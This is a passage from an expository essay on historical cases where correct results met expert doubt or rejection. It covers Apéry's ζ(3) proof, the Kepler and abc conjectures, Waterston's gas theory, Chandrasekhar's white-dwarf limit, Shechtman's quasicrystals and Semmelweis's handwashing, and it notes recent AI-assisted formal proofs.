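*n*³*u*(*n*) = (34*n*³ − 51*n*² + 27*n* − 5)*u*(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 1)³*u*(*n* − 2)

The rule produces the sequence *a* from the starting values 0 and 6, and the sequence *b* from 1 and 5. For *n* = 2 the bracket equals 117, so the next *b* is (117 × 5 − 1)/8 = 73 and the next *a* is (117 × 6 − 0)/8 = 87.75. Dividing each term of *a* by the matching term of *b* gives the approximations to ζ(3).

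| *n* | *b*(*n*) | *a*(*n*) | *a*(*n*)/*b*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 73 | 87.75 | 1.2020548 |
| 3 | 1445 | 1736.9722… | 1.2020569012 |

The true value is 1.2020569032, so the third approximation is already correct to eight decimal places.

The hardest thing to believe was that every *b* is a whole number. Computing *b*(*n*) requires dividing by *n*³, after dividing by all the smaller cubes in earlier steps. The division comes out exactly every time, though one would expect a fraction with an enormous denominator by the tenth step. At *n* = 3, for example, the rule gives 39,015/27, which is 1445, and the next value is 33,001. In *Some wonderful formulae* (1979), van der Poorten writes that it "happens to happen" that these numbers are all whole.

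Each *b*(*n*) is whole because it is also a sum of products of whole numbers. For *n* = 2 the sum is 1 + 4 × 9 + 1 × 36 = 73, and a similar sum built from squared entries of Pascal's triangle works for every *n*. Van der Poorten calls the proof that these sums obey Apéry's rule quite non-trivial and credits Don Zagier with an ingenious argument for it.

The proof depends on this property. The *a*(*n*) are not whole, but multiplying them by 2*d*³ makes them whole, where *d* is the smallest number divisible by everything from 1 to *n*. Suppose that ζ(3) were a fraction *p*/*q*. Then

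2*qd*³ × (*b*(*n*)ζ(3) − *a*(*n*))

would be a whole number. It is also positive, so it would have to be at least 1. However, *d*³ is less than 27ⁿ, while the difference in the bracket shrinks in the long run by a factor of about 34 at each step. The product therefore falls below 1 for large *n*, which is a contradiction, and ζ(3) cannot be a fraction. If the *b*(*n*) had the denominators one would expect, clearing them would take a much larger multiplier, and the argument would fail.

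Batut and Mendes France say that Apéry had found every step of the proof but did not want to write out the details. Soon after the conference, Henri Cohen and van der Poorten filled the apparent gaps with Zagier's help. Mendes France had written in the magazine *La Recherche* that Hendrik Lenstra also took part, but he has since corrected this as an error. Within about two months of the lecture, it was clear that Apéry was right.

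The listeners who left had good reasons to doubt the lecture, but anyone who concluded that the theorem was unproved because the argument was nonsense had made a false rejection. The error was short-lived because anyone could test some consequences of Apéry's claims in minutes. By contrast, Heegner's proof concluded that there is no tenth field, which everyone already believed, so no calculation could have produced a surprising result that led a sceptic to read the proof.

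By October 1978 Frits Beukers had a shorter proof, which gets the same kind of approximations from integrals and avoids Apéry's rule. Eberl (2019), in *The Irrationality of ζ(3)*, turned Beukers's argument into a formal proof. This confirms the theorem but does not check the steps that caused the disbelief in Marseille.

### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

Louis de Branges could not offer his colleagues a quick numerical test. In the 1980s he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which concerns functions given by an endless sum,

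*f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + …

where *z* is a complex number at a distance of less than 1 from zero. If such a function never takes the same value twice, the conjecture limits how large the coefficients can be: *a*₂ has size at most 2, *a*₃ at most 3, and so on. The function *z* + 2*z*² + 3*z*³ + … reaches every one of these limits. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and had proved it only for the first few coefficients.

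De Branges had previously announced incorrect solutions to famous problems. His new proof was in a very long manuscript that relied on methods he had largely developed himself. As with Royen's inequality, experts mostly refused to read the proof rather than judging it to be wrong.

De Branges visited Leningrad and presented the proof to a seminar of specialists, who took the time to work through it with him and confirmed it. One of them, Isaak Milin, had shown earlier that the Bieberbach conjecture would follow from an inequality about the logarithm of *f*(*z*)/*z*, and de Branges had proved that inequality. Milin and his colleagues therefore already knew why the result would matter and had the classical tools to test it. They also helped separate the argument from the rest of the manuscript. Other mathematicians could then check the shorter version themselves, and the doubts ended quickly.

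De Branges's record was useful evidence about whether his next proof would be right, but someone still had to read the proof. The seminar had an advantage over a single referee because several people with different knowledge could question de Branges in person for as long as they needed.

### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

By the late 1990s, Thomas Hales had a proof of a conjecture that Johannes Kepler made in the seventeenth century, but referees could not settle every doubt about the proof despite a serious effort. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, describes the theorem as the claim that the way supermarkets stack oranges has the highest possible average density. Such a stack fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

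Infinitely many balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways, so Hales first had to reduce the problem to a finite one. He divided space into regions around each ball and gave each cluster of neighboring balls a score that limits how dense the packing can be there. He then used a computer to list the possible clusters and show that none could score higher than those in the orange stack. This took a very large number of calculations, with guaranteed bounds on the rounding errors.

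A panel of referees worked on the proof for years. They found no fatal mistake and became nearly certain that it was correct, but they could not check all the computer work and would not fully vouch for the proof. The journal published it anyway. The referees had suspended judgment on part of the proof rather than wrongly rejecting it, which was reasonable because a person can read an argument for why a program should give the right answer but cannot repeat its calculations by hand.

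Conventional review can work well, if slowly, when a proof is mostly text. Bailey recalls that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1993, contained an error. Readers correctly objected, and Wiles repaired the proof with his former student Richard Taylor. The final version took months of painstaking work to verify.

Hales wanted more than near certainty, so he started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He and his collaborators used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle to formalize the written argument, the mathematics it relied on, and the results of the computer calculations. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 work-years and the formal proof at about 500,000 lines. Flyspeck verified a revised version of the proof, which Hales had reorganized to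 make it easier to formalize, rather than the text the referees had read. It still removed any serious doubt about the theorem.

No journal could ask for 20 work-years to check an ordinary paper, but formal checking now takes far less human work. In 2026 AI systems began to turn written proofs into formal ones with little human help. Hales reports that in March the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, about a week after finishing the one in eight dimensions. The first version of the 24-dimensional proof had about 500,000 lines, which later editing cut to about 200,000. In September Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

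These systems started from proofs that mathematicians already understood and accepted. Formalizing an argument is much harder when experts disagree about what one of its steps means.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is such an argument. The conjecture is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers, each counted once. Usually *c* is smaller than *r*, but in 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30, and 128 is about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture says that for any power greater than 1, even slightly greater, only finitely many such sums have *c* larger than *r* raised to that power.

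Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, announced his proof in 2012. It rests on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers.

Mochizuki gives a simplified picture of the idea behind that step in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). He links each number in one copy of the whole numbers to its *N*th power in a second copy. For *N* = 2, this links 2 to 4, 3 to 9, 5 to 25 and 6 to 36. The link preserves multiplication, because 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 9 = 36, but not addition, because 2 + 3 = 5 while 4 + 9 is 13, not 25.

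The logarithm of a number, which Mochizuki calls its height, measures the number's size. Taking the *N*th power multiplies the height by *N*. IUT is supposed to provide a way of comparing the two copies that nevertheless leaves the height almost unchanged. If *N* times a height *h* exceeds *h* by at most some fixed error *E*, then *h* can be at most *E*/(*N* − 1). The heights that matter for the abc conjecture would then have an upper limit, and the conjecture would follow.

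The proof depends on keeping the error small. Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating the copies as the same ordinary objects, and concluded that comparing them consistently introduces an error so large that the inequality no longer limits anything. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified too much and that the copies must stay distinct. Most mathematicians with an opinion side with Scholze and Stix, and nobody outside Mochizuki's circle has explained to their satisfaction how keeping the copies distinct would fix the disputed step.

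In April 2020, after eight years of debate, the roughly 600-page proof was accepted for publication. Yirka (2020), in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)*, notes that Mochizuki is editor in chief of the journal, which belongs to his own institute. Acceptance there changed few minds. In the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit says that there is no known valid proof and describes the remaining believers as a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham. Woit is a blunt critic of the proof, but ZEN University, a Japanese institution that is trying to verify inter-universal Teichmüller theory, also concedes on its page *ZEN Mathematics Center* that mathematicians have yet to reach a consensus on it.

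The rejection of Mochizuki's proof is therefore not yet a known case of experts failing to recognize a correct result. If Scholze and Stix are right, the journal was wrong to accept the proof, but if they are wrong, theirs is one of the most prominent false rejections in modern mathematics. The evidence so far favors them, because they identified a specific step as faulty and years of replies have not persuaded other specialists that the step is valid.

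Formalization might settle the matter, and two efforts are under way, one of them Mochizuki's own. He plans to formalize IUT in Lean in five stages, beginning with the disputed step. In April 2026 he wrote that his group was still in an early part of the first stage, with a skeleton of code that was not ready for release. He considers the logic of the theory simple and values Lean mainly as a way of communicating it. He thinks other mathematicians won't study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying it. A machine-checked record could give them that confidence before they study the theory.

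The description of the circle is fair, and it would fit Heegner and de Branges too. But the first stage, which formalizes the step from one statement to the next, can show only that the second statement follows from the first as the code expresses it. Critics could accept that and still deny that Mochizuki's earlier papers prove the first statement in the form the code assumes. Mochizuki himself writes that the first stage mainly shows that the real interest is in the second stage, the proof of Theorem 3.11.

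The other effort is Project LANA at ZEN University, led by the mathematician Fumiharu Kato. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* describes it as an international collaboration. Besides checking IUT, the project aims to build a Lean library for *anabelian geometry*, the established field from which the theory grew. It presented an interim report on July 17, 2026. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) lists topics including the current evaluation of the theory, the remaining issues, and the relation to Scholze and Stix's objection.

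A complete formal proof would end the dispute in Mochizuki's favor, provided it proves the right statement. Failure would be harder to interpret, because if the work stalls at the disputed step, supporters can say that the team needs more time or has misunderstood the theory, much as they have said about human readers. The outcome would be clearer if someone used the code to derive a contradiction from one of Mochizuki's claims.

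Meanwhile, someone else may prove the abc conjecture. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it, along with other results in number theory, relying heavily on the company's Claude model. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic araştırmacısı, yapay zekayla matematiğin önemli problemlerini çözdüğünü öne sürdü* reports that he released 41 Lean files containing the statements of the results, with the proofs to follow. Such a proof would not show whether Mochizuki's argument works, just as Stark's proof did not show whether Heegner's did. It would also give Mochizuki's critics little reason to reexamine his argument, because they never doubted that the conjecture might be true, only that his argument proves it.

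## Physics and materials science: Waterston, Chandrasekhar and Shechtman

Physicists can reject a derivation without finding a mistake in it if they doubt its assumptions about nature. Two referees rejected John James Waterston's theory of gases this way in 1846, and Arthur Eddington, the most influential astrophysicist of his time, rejected Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's theory of burnt-out stars this way in 1935. Dan Shechtman faced a different difficulty in 1982, when he photographed a pattern that a correct theorem seemed to rule out.

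### Waterston's theory of gases

Waterston was a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay. In December 1845 he submitted a paper to the Royal Society in London that treats a gas as a crowd of tiny elastic molecules flying about freely. The gas presses on its container because the molecules keep hitting the walls. If they fly twice as fast, they hit the walls twice as often and twice as hard, so the pressure is four times as high. In modern notation, *N* molecules of mass *m* and typical speed *v* in a volume *V* produce a pressure *P* given by

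*PV* = ⅓*Nmv*²

Daniel Bernoulli had already described gases as moving molecules in 1738. In 1821 John Herapath assumed that temperature was proportional to the speed of the molecules, and could not make the theory fit the facts. Waterston assumed that it was proportional to the square of the speed, and therefore to the molecules' energy of motion. Pressure times volume (*PV*) then rises in proportion to temperature, as experiments had shown.

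Waterston also claimed that in a mixture of gases, the molecules of each gas have the same average energy, so light molecules move faster than heavy ones. An oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule, so the hydrogen must move four times as fast. This explained the known rates at which gases diffuse, and why equal volumes of two gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. If *P*, *V* and *mv*² are the same for both gases, *N* must be too. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008) calls the equal-energy claim the first statement of the equipartition theorem, a basic result of statistical physics.

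Some of the paper was wrong. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree if it can expand than if it cannot, and a numerical slip led Waterston to calculate the ratio of the two amounts as 4/3. His theory gives 5/3, because speeding up the molecules takes three units of energy and pushing back the surroundings takes two more. Even 5/3 fits only gases whose molecules are single atoms, such as mercury vapor. The ratio for air is about 1.4 because its molecules also rotate.

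Waterston's proof of the equal-energy law was also weak. Lord Rayleigh, the physicist who later rescued the paper, found it unsatisfactory, but he thought no better of the proof James Clerk Maxwell gave fifteen years after Waterston. As late as 1900, Rayleigh wrote in *The Law of Partition of Kinetic Energy* that hardly any two authors fully agreed about the wider theory that grew out of the law.

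### The referees and the missing manuscript

In a report to the Royal Society dated 9 May 1846, the astronomer John William Lubbock called Waterston's paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society", although the Society had already heard it in March. The other referee, the Oxford geometry professor Baden Powell, reviewed it more carefully. He praised Waterston's skill and noticed that many of the results agreed with measurements, but he found it "very difficult to admit" that a gas exerts pressure through the impacts of its molecules, and did not consider this a satisfactory basis for a mathematical theory.

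Powell was right that nobody had shown gases to consist of moving molecules, and he could fairly have asked Waterston to present the idea as a hypothesis. But he gave too little weight to the agreement he had noticed. One assumption accounted for the pressure of gases, their diffusion and the number of molecules in a given volume, which was a good reason to publish the theory and let others test it. Lubbock was wrong to reject the paper as "nonsense".

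Historians differ on how much to blame the referees. Bushell (2023), an archivist at the Royal Society, points out in *Every cloud* that many scientists did not yet believe in atoms. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography finds the referees harsh, because by 1845 a substantial part of the scientific community accepted that heat and mechanical energy were related. The astronomer John Herschel's reaction suggests that the referees were close to ordinary opinion. In July 1846 Waterston wrote to him that several journals had rejected the gas paper. In August Herschel drafted a reply saying that this did not surprise him, and that the mechanical explanation of heat had its advocates but he had a low opinion of it himself. He never sent the reply, because Waterston had given no address except "London".

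The Royal Society kept the manuscript and offered only to have it copied at Waterston's expense. According to the usual account, he had no copy of his own and so could not publish elsewhere, but this is hard to reconcile with the journal rejections he reported to Herschel. He may have sent the journals a shorter version, like the three-page paper he sent to Herschel.

After wrongly rejecting Waterston's paper, the Royal Society printed only a brief abstract that gave little idea of its contents. The equal-energy law appeared in print in 1851, in a report of a British Association meeting, and a German summary may have influenced August Krönig, who revived the theory of moving molecules in 1856. In 1876 a correspondent told Maxwell about Waterston's early work, but Maxwell apparently took no interest. Waterston disappeared in Edinburgh in 1883 and may have drowned. In 1891 Rayleigh, then secretary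 of the Royal Society, saw the manuscript mentioned in one of Waterston's papers on sound and found it in the archives. The Society published it in 1892.

Rayleigh thought the failure to publish had probably set the subject back ten or fifteen years. Even so, he advised unknown authors to win recognition first with limited work that others can easily judge. Bushell mocks this as "mental gymnastics" in defense of the Society. It is sound practical advice, and Heegner might have benefited from it, but it leaves the author to make up for the referees' failings.

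### Why electrons cannot hold up a heavy white dwarf

A white dwarf is a star that has used up its fuel and shrunk to about the size of the Earth. Under quantum mechanics, no two of its electrons can be in the same state, so packing them into a smaller space forces them to move faster, and this motion produces the pressure that holds the star up.

If the star shrinks to half its radius, each electron's momentum doubles. A slow electron's energy is proportional to the square of its momentum, so it quadruples, while the star's gravitational energy only doubles. Because the electrons' energy grows faster as the star shrinks, they balance gravity at some radius. In a heavier star, though, the electrons approach the speed of light, and their energy becomes proportional to their momentum. Halving the radius then doubles both energies, so shrinking no longer helps the electrons balance gravity.

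The outcome then depends only on mass. Doubling the mass at a fixed radius quadruples the energy of gravity but multiplies the energy of the fast electrons by only about two and a half. Above a certain mass, gravity is therefore stronger at every radius, and nothing in this theory can stop the collapse.

Chandrasekhar's limit is 5.728 times the mass of the Sun, divided by the square of the number of protons and neutrons per electron. In most white dwarfs that number is close to 2, so the limit is 5.728/4, or about 1.43 solar masses.

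Chandrasekhar made his first calculation of the maximum mass of a white dwarf in 1930, at the age of 19, on a ship from India to England. Trimble (2011), in *Chandrasekhar and the history of astronomy*, explains that Wilhelm Anderson's formulas of 1929 had implied a maximum mass and that Edmund Stoner had calculated one earlier in 1930. Both treated the star as a ball of uniform density. Chandrasekhar used a more realistic model, in which the density rises toward the center so that pressure and gravity balance at every depth. *Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits before Chandrasekhar* (2011) puts Stoner's limit about 20% higher than Chandrasekhar's.

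### Eddington's objections

By January 1935 Chandrasekhar had worked out exactly how a white dwarf's radius depends on its mass, and he presented the results at a meeting of the Royal Astronomical Society in London. Eddington spoke next. He saw that, if the theory was right, a heavy star would have to keep contracting until it was a few kilometers across and its gravity trapped its light. He considered this almost a reductio ad absurdum. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (Bonolis, 2017) quotes his wish for a law of nature "to prevent the star from behaving in this absurd way". Astronomers now call such an object a black hole, and Trimble thinks Eddington's description is as good a prediction of one as any from the eighteenth century.

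The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had also refused to accept the collapse. In a 1932 paper he derived a similar limit and found nothing in quantum theory to keep a heavier star from shrinking to a point. Since heavier stars exist, he concluded that quantum mechanics must fail inside them. He overlooked the possibility that ordinary gas pressure supports these stars while they are hot enough, and that they collapse later.

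Eddington also had a technical objection to the formula for the pressure of fast electrons. He could find no flaw in the usual mathematical derivation, but he distrusted the result because it combined relativistic mechanics with a quantum theory that was not relativistic. It was fair to ask for a better derivation. Chandrasekhar and the Danish physicist Christian Møller supplied one later in 1935, starting from Paul Dirac's relativistic equation for the electron, but Eddington rejected that too.

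Eddington could have raised a stronger objection. In Chandrasekhar's calculation, the star's radius falls to zero at the limit and its central density becomes infinite, which *On the Critical Mass* describes as an unproven assumption. In 1964 Chandrasekhar studied the question with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and found that a star becomes unstable before it reaches that state. He later told his biographer that Eddington could have discovered this in the 1930s if he had accepted the limit and asked what happened next.

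Eddington's basic mistake was to treat a conclusion he disliked as evidence against well-supported physics. He believed that all stars end as white dwarfs. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) remarks that he was almost correct, though for the wrong reasons. The great majority of stars do become white dwarfs, because many heavy stars shed enough gas to fall below Chandrasekhar's limit.

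Eddington's stubbornness probably had more to do with his own work than with Chandrasekhar. Nauenberg, a physicist who has studied Stoner's papers, found that Eddington had earlier encouraged Stoner to pursue the same relativistic formula. But by 1935 Eddington was building a "fundamental theory" to unite relativity and quantum physics. According to Universe Today, Chandrasekhar remembered asking Eddington how much of that theory depended on his ideas about fast electrons, and Eddington answered, "Why, all of it."

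*Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* also describes overtones of age, authority and race in the dispute between Eddington, a famous English professor, and Chandrasekhar, a young Indian. Trimble reports that the historian Matthew Stanley has fairly firmly ruled out racial prejudice. Eddington could be just as rude to established English colleagues. He once declined to read a paper by Edward Milne on the grounds that it would be absurd to pretend Milne had the remotest chance of being right.

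### What physicists said in private

Most physicists who followed the dispute thought Eddington was plainly wrong. Léon Rosenfeld, who worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, read Eddington's manuscript twice and told Chandrasekhar that it was "the wildest nonsense". Bohr saw nothing wrong with Chandrasekhar's theory. Rosenfeld suggested sending the manuscript confidentially to Wolfgang Pauli, who had discovered the exclusion principle that keeps electrons apart, and asking for an authoritative reply. Pauli thought Eddington did not understand physics, but he did not publish this opinion.

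Bonolis gives several reasons for this silence. Eddington was powerful, yet many physicists no longer took him seriously and saw no point in arguing with him. They were also busy with nuclear physics and quantum theory, and white dwarfs seemed a side issue. So astronomers, who still regarded Eddington as an authority, didn't hear what physicists thought of him. William McCrea, who attended the January meeting, regretted decades later that he had not objected.

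Chandrasekhar was not quite right when he recalled that his supporters "never came out publicly". Møller put his name to the 1935 reply, and in 1936 Rudolf Peierls published a proof in the Royal Astronomical Society's journal that answered another of Eddington's arguments. Peierls later said that he had written it to counter Eddington and that he knew no physicist who doubted Chandrasekhar's use of the formula. But the paper was a narrow technical proof, and few astronomers would have learned from it how isolated Eddington was.

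### How the limit gained acceptance

Chandrasekhar remembered that astronomers "without exception thought that I was wrong". His later biographer Wali likewise says in *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington* (1982) that astronomers rejected the theory for many years because Eddington had ridiculed it. Nauenberg objects in *Placing Chandra's work in historical context* (2011) that some often-repeated statements about the early reception contradict the publications and letters of the time. For instance, the German physicist Friedrich Hund took the limiting mass for granted as early as 1936, in a long review of matter at high pressure.

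MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute* notes that no direct evidence then favored either side. Astronomers knew the masses of very few white dwarfs, and some of the figures were badly wrong. Estimates for van Maanen's star in the late 1930s ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 solar masses, well above Chandrasekhar's limit, whereas the modern value is about 0.7. Given such data, it was sensible for an astronomer to suspend judgment. Eddington wrongly rejected the limit, but the profession as a whole cannot be said to have done so.

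The limit became a standard part of the theory of stars without any single decisive test. Chandrasekhar set out the theory in a textbook in 1939, and the theory followed from physics that laboratory experiments supported. The discovery of pulsars in the 1960s showed that some stars collapse past the white dwarf stage into neutron stars. Chandrasekhar won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1983.

In the spring of 1935 Chandrasekhar and the mathematician John von Neumann started to examine collapsing stars with general relativity. Von Neumann soon left Cambridge, and Chandrasekhar, discouraged by the dispute, dropped the problem for almost thirty years. Trimble suggests that the dispute may also have helped him, by starting his productive habit of mastering a subject, writing a book about it and moving on.

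### Shechtman's forbidden pattern

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, put a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese under an electron microscope. When electrons pass through a crystal, its regularly arranged atoms scatter them into a pattern of sharp spots. Shechtman's spots lay in rings of ten, and the pattern looked the same after a turn of 36 degrees. Crystallographers had a short proof that no periodic crystal can produce a pattern with this symmetry.

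The atoms of a periodic crystal follow a lattice, a set of points that repeats at fixed intervals. In a flat lattice, one can choose two steps, *a* and *b*, so that every point can be reached from any other by taking a whole number of each. If turning the lattice by an angle θ puts it exactly back on itself, the turn changes *a* into *pa* + *qb* and *b* into *ra* + *sb*, where *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are whole numbers. The sum *p* + *s*, called the trace of the rotation, must therefore also be whole.

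The trace does not depend on which two steps one uses to describe the rotation. With two ordinary perpendicular steps of equal length it comes to 2 cos θ, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number too. It lies between −2 and 2, which leaves five possibilities:

| 2 cos θ | Smallest angle of turn | Turns in a full circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360° | 1 |
| 1 | 60° | 6 |
| 0 | 90° | 4 |
| −1 | 120° | 3 |
| −2 | 180° | 2 |

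For a fivefold rotation, 2 cos θ is about 0.618, and for a tenfold rotation it is about 1.618. Neither value is an integer, so a lattice cannot have either symmetry. In three dimensions the trace is 1 + 2 cos θ, which is an integer only when 2 cos θ is, so the same five rotations are possible.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to structures that repeat. Crystallographers had also wrongly assumed that only a repeating structure can produce sharp spots. A row of atoms separated by long (L) and short (S) gaps provides a counterexample. The row starts as L, and at each step every L becomes LS and every S becomes L, giving LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. This rule fixes every gap, but the row never settles into a repeating block. If it did, the ratio of long to short gaps would be a ratio of whole numbers, but it approaches the golden ratio, 1.618…, which is irrational. Such a row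 still scatters waves into sharp spots. Shechtman's alloy had a similar kind of order in three dimensions.

Shechtman had no such explanation in 1982, and by his own account most colleagues did not believe him. The head of his research group handed him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. In 1984 he and Ilan Blech sent a paper to the *Journal of Applied Physics*. The editor rejected it without review because it seemed unlikely to interest physicists, not because it seemed wrong. A shorter paper, with John Cahn and Denis Gratias as additional authors, came out in *Physical Review Letters* that November. Within weeks Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such structures, which they called quasicrystals, and other laboratories soon made quasicrystals of their own.

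### Pauling's twinned crystals

Linus Pauling, one of the most famous chemists of the century, was still not convinced. In 1985 he proposed that the alloy consisted of ordinary cubic crystals that had grown together at fixed angles. Such *twins* are common. Each crystal produces a permitted pattern, but several overlapping patterns can appear to have a forbidden symmetry. This was a good alternative explanation, and anyone who claimed to have found a quasicrystal had to rule it out.

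Microscopists could test Pauling's twinning model by narrowing the electron beam. If the model were right, a narrow enough beam would hit only one twin and the tenfold pattern would break up, but it stayed intact. They could also form an image from the electrons in a single spot of the pattern. One twin should then have appeared bright and its neighbors dark, but the whole grain lit up. Shechtman had looked for twins in this way in 1982 and found none. Higher-resolution images also failed to show the boundaries that the model required.

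Pauling responded by changing the size of his proposed cubic cells. A cell with a very large number of atoms produces so many possible spots that some will fall close to those in almost any pattern. By then his explanation fitted the data mainly because he kept adjusting it.

Crystallographers who wanted X-ray evidence had a better case. Electrons often scatter several times inside a sample, which makes their patterns harder to interpret, and the first grains were too small to measure individually with X-rays. From 1987 researchers grew larger quasicrystals, and X-rays showed the same forbidden symmetry. Most of the remaining critics then conceded, but Pauling held to his view until he died in 1994.

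In the early 1990s the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal. The term now covers any solid whose diffraction pattern consists essentially of sharp spots, even if its structure does not repeat. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

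## Medicine and geology: Semmelweis, Wegener and the bacterium behind ulcers

Ignaz Semmelweis, Alfred Wegener and Barry Marshall are the usual examples of people who were right when the experts were wrong. All three were largely right, but the evidence each first offered left a serious objection open. Shechtman, by contrast, had checked the best rival explanation before he published. Historians who have examined what the critics could have known at the time support only part of the popular story, in which the three men had proof and their professions refused to look at it.

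### Childbed fever in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that women can get in the days after giving birth. From 1841, the Vienna General Hospital trained medical students only in the first of its two maternity clinics and midwives only in the second. Over the next six years, 9.9% of the mothers in the first clinic died of the fever, compared with 3.9% in the second.

Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, was the assistant in the first clinic. In 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student accidentally cut him during an autopsy. The article *Ignaz Semmelweis* describes how Semmelweis noticed that Kolletschka's symptoms resembled those of the dying women. Doctors and students went straight from the morgue to the delivery ward, so he concluded that their hands carried matter from the corpses. In May 1847 he had them start washing in a chlorine solution. He later reported these deaths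 from childbed fever:

| Year | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,319 (1.3%) |

In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, the difference in death rates between the clinics disappeared. The first clinic's rate had fallen by a factor of nine since 1846. The second clinic's rate had also fallen by more than half, so something besides handwashing may have helped.

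Semmelweis soon found that childbed fever could come from living patients as well as corpses. In October 1847 a woman with an infected cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the doctors began their rounds, and 11 of the next 12 women they examined caught the fever. He then made everyone disinfect their hands before each examination. His final theory was that every case came from decaying animal matter, whether from a corpse, another patient or the mother's own body.

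Semmelweis was right that hands spread childbed fever and that washing them helped prevent it, but decaying matter itself was not the cause. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* notes that Louis Pasteur cultured the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from a patient's blood about 30 years later. It also names two doctors, Alexander Gordon in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1843, who had already suspected that birth attendants spread the disease.

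### What the critics of Semmelweis had to go on

Semmelweis left the first announcement to a friend, Ferdinand von Hebra, who reported in December 1847 that chlorine washing had cut mortality from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, point out that the 18% figure came from April and May 1847, two unusually bad months. From January to March, without any chlorine washing, only 27 of 928 mothers had died, or 2.9%. Semmelweis's explanation was that the previous assistant had seldom visited the morgue that winter, and that deaths rose in April after Semmelweis took over and began dissecting nearly every morning. But he did not set this out until his book appeared in 1861.

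Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had visited the clinic, published better evidence in April 1849, giving the first clinic's mortality for every year from 1840 to 1848. The following year an editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied that the fall in mortality might have had some other cause, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". According to Kadar and Croft, Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, rejected the evidence for the same reason.

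Mortality in the first clinic did fluctuate without any change in handwashing, from 31% of mothers in December 1842 to 0.5% in July 1843. But the annual rate never fell below 6.9% between 1841 and 1846. Wieger also reported that the hospital had once exchanged the wards of the two clinics and that the deaths had continued in the first clinic's new rooms, which counted against bad air in the building as the cause. However, he had tried and failed to produce the infection in rabbits.

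The Paris editors said the doctrine was unproved, not wrong, so they suspended judgment rather than falsely rejecting it. Others went further. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* lists some of the rival theories: Carl Braun blamed foul air and Ede Flórián Birly blamed the bowels. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs asked why a contagion should kill only new mothers. It was a fair question, but Kolletschka's death suggested that the poison had to enter through a wound, such as one left by childbirth.

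Historians disagree about why so many doctors resisted Semmelweis's theory. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than philosophers have supposed, which makes the resistance less puzzling. Kadar and Croft say she believes that he had already announced two other "only causes" and lost credibility. They reply that he never published those earlier versions. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) reports a study concluding that the evidence was strong enough but did not fit accepted ways of thinking. Kadar and Croft have the best support because they quote an objection that a critic printed at the time. But one editorial and one hospital chief do not represent all of European medicine, and doctors who found the theory strange probably also demanded stronger evidence.

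Semmelweis made things worse by waiting to publish his book. He first lectured on his discovery in May 1850, but the book came out eleven years later, and much of it attacked his critics. Still, he had more support than the legend suggests. In January 1852 an American medical notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his testimony "overwhelming".

Admirers have also added false details to the story. Barron Lerner's *Searching for Semmelweis* describes an exhibition that included an invented tribute from the surgeon Joseph Lister, and mentions the false claim that Semmelweis died of the disease he had fought. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant*, challenge the belief that Vienna dropped his methods after he left in 1849 and that deaths returned to their old level. Semmelweis's own figures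 show that deaths stayed lower. From 1850 to 1858, 3.7% of mothers in the first clinic died, and only the 1854 rate, 9.1%, came close to the old one.
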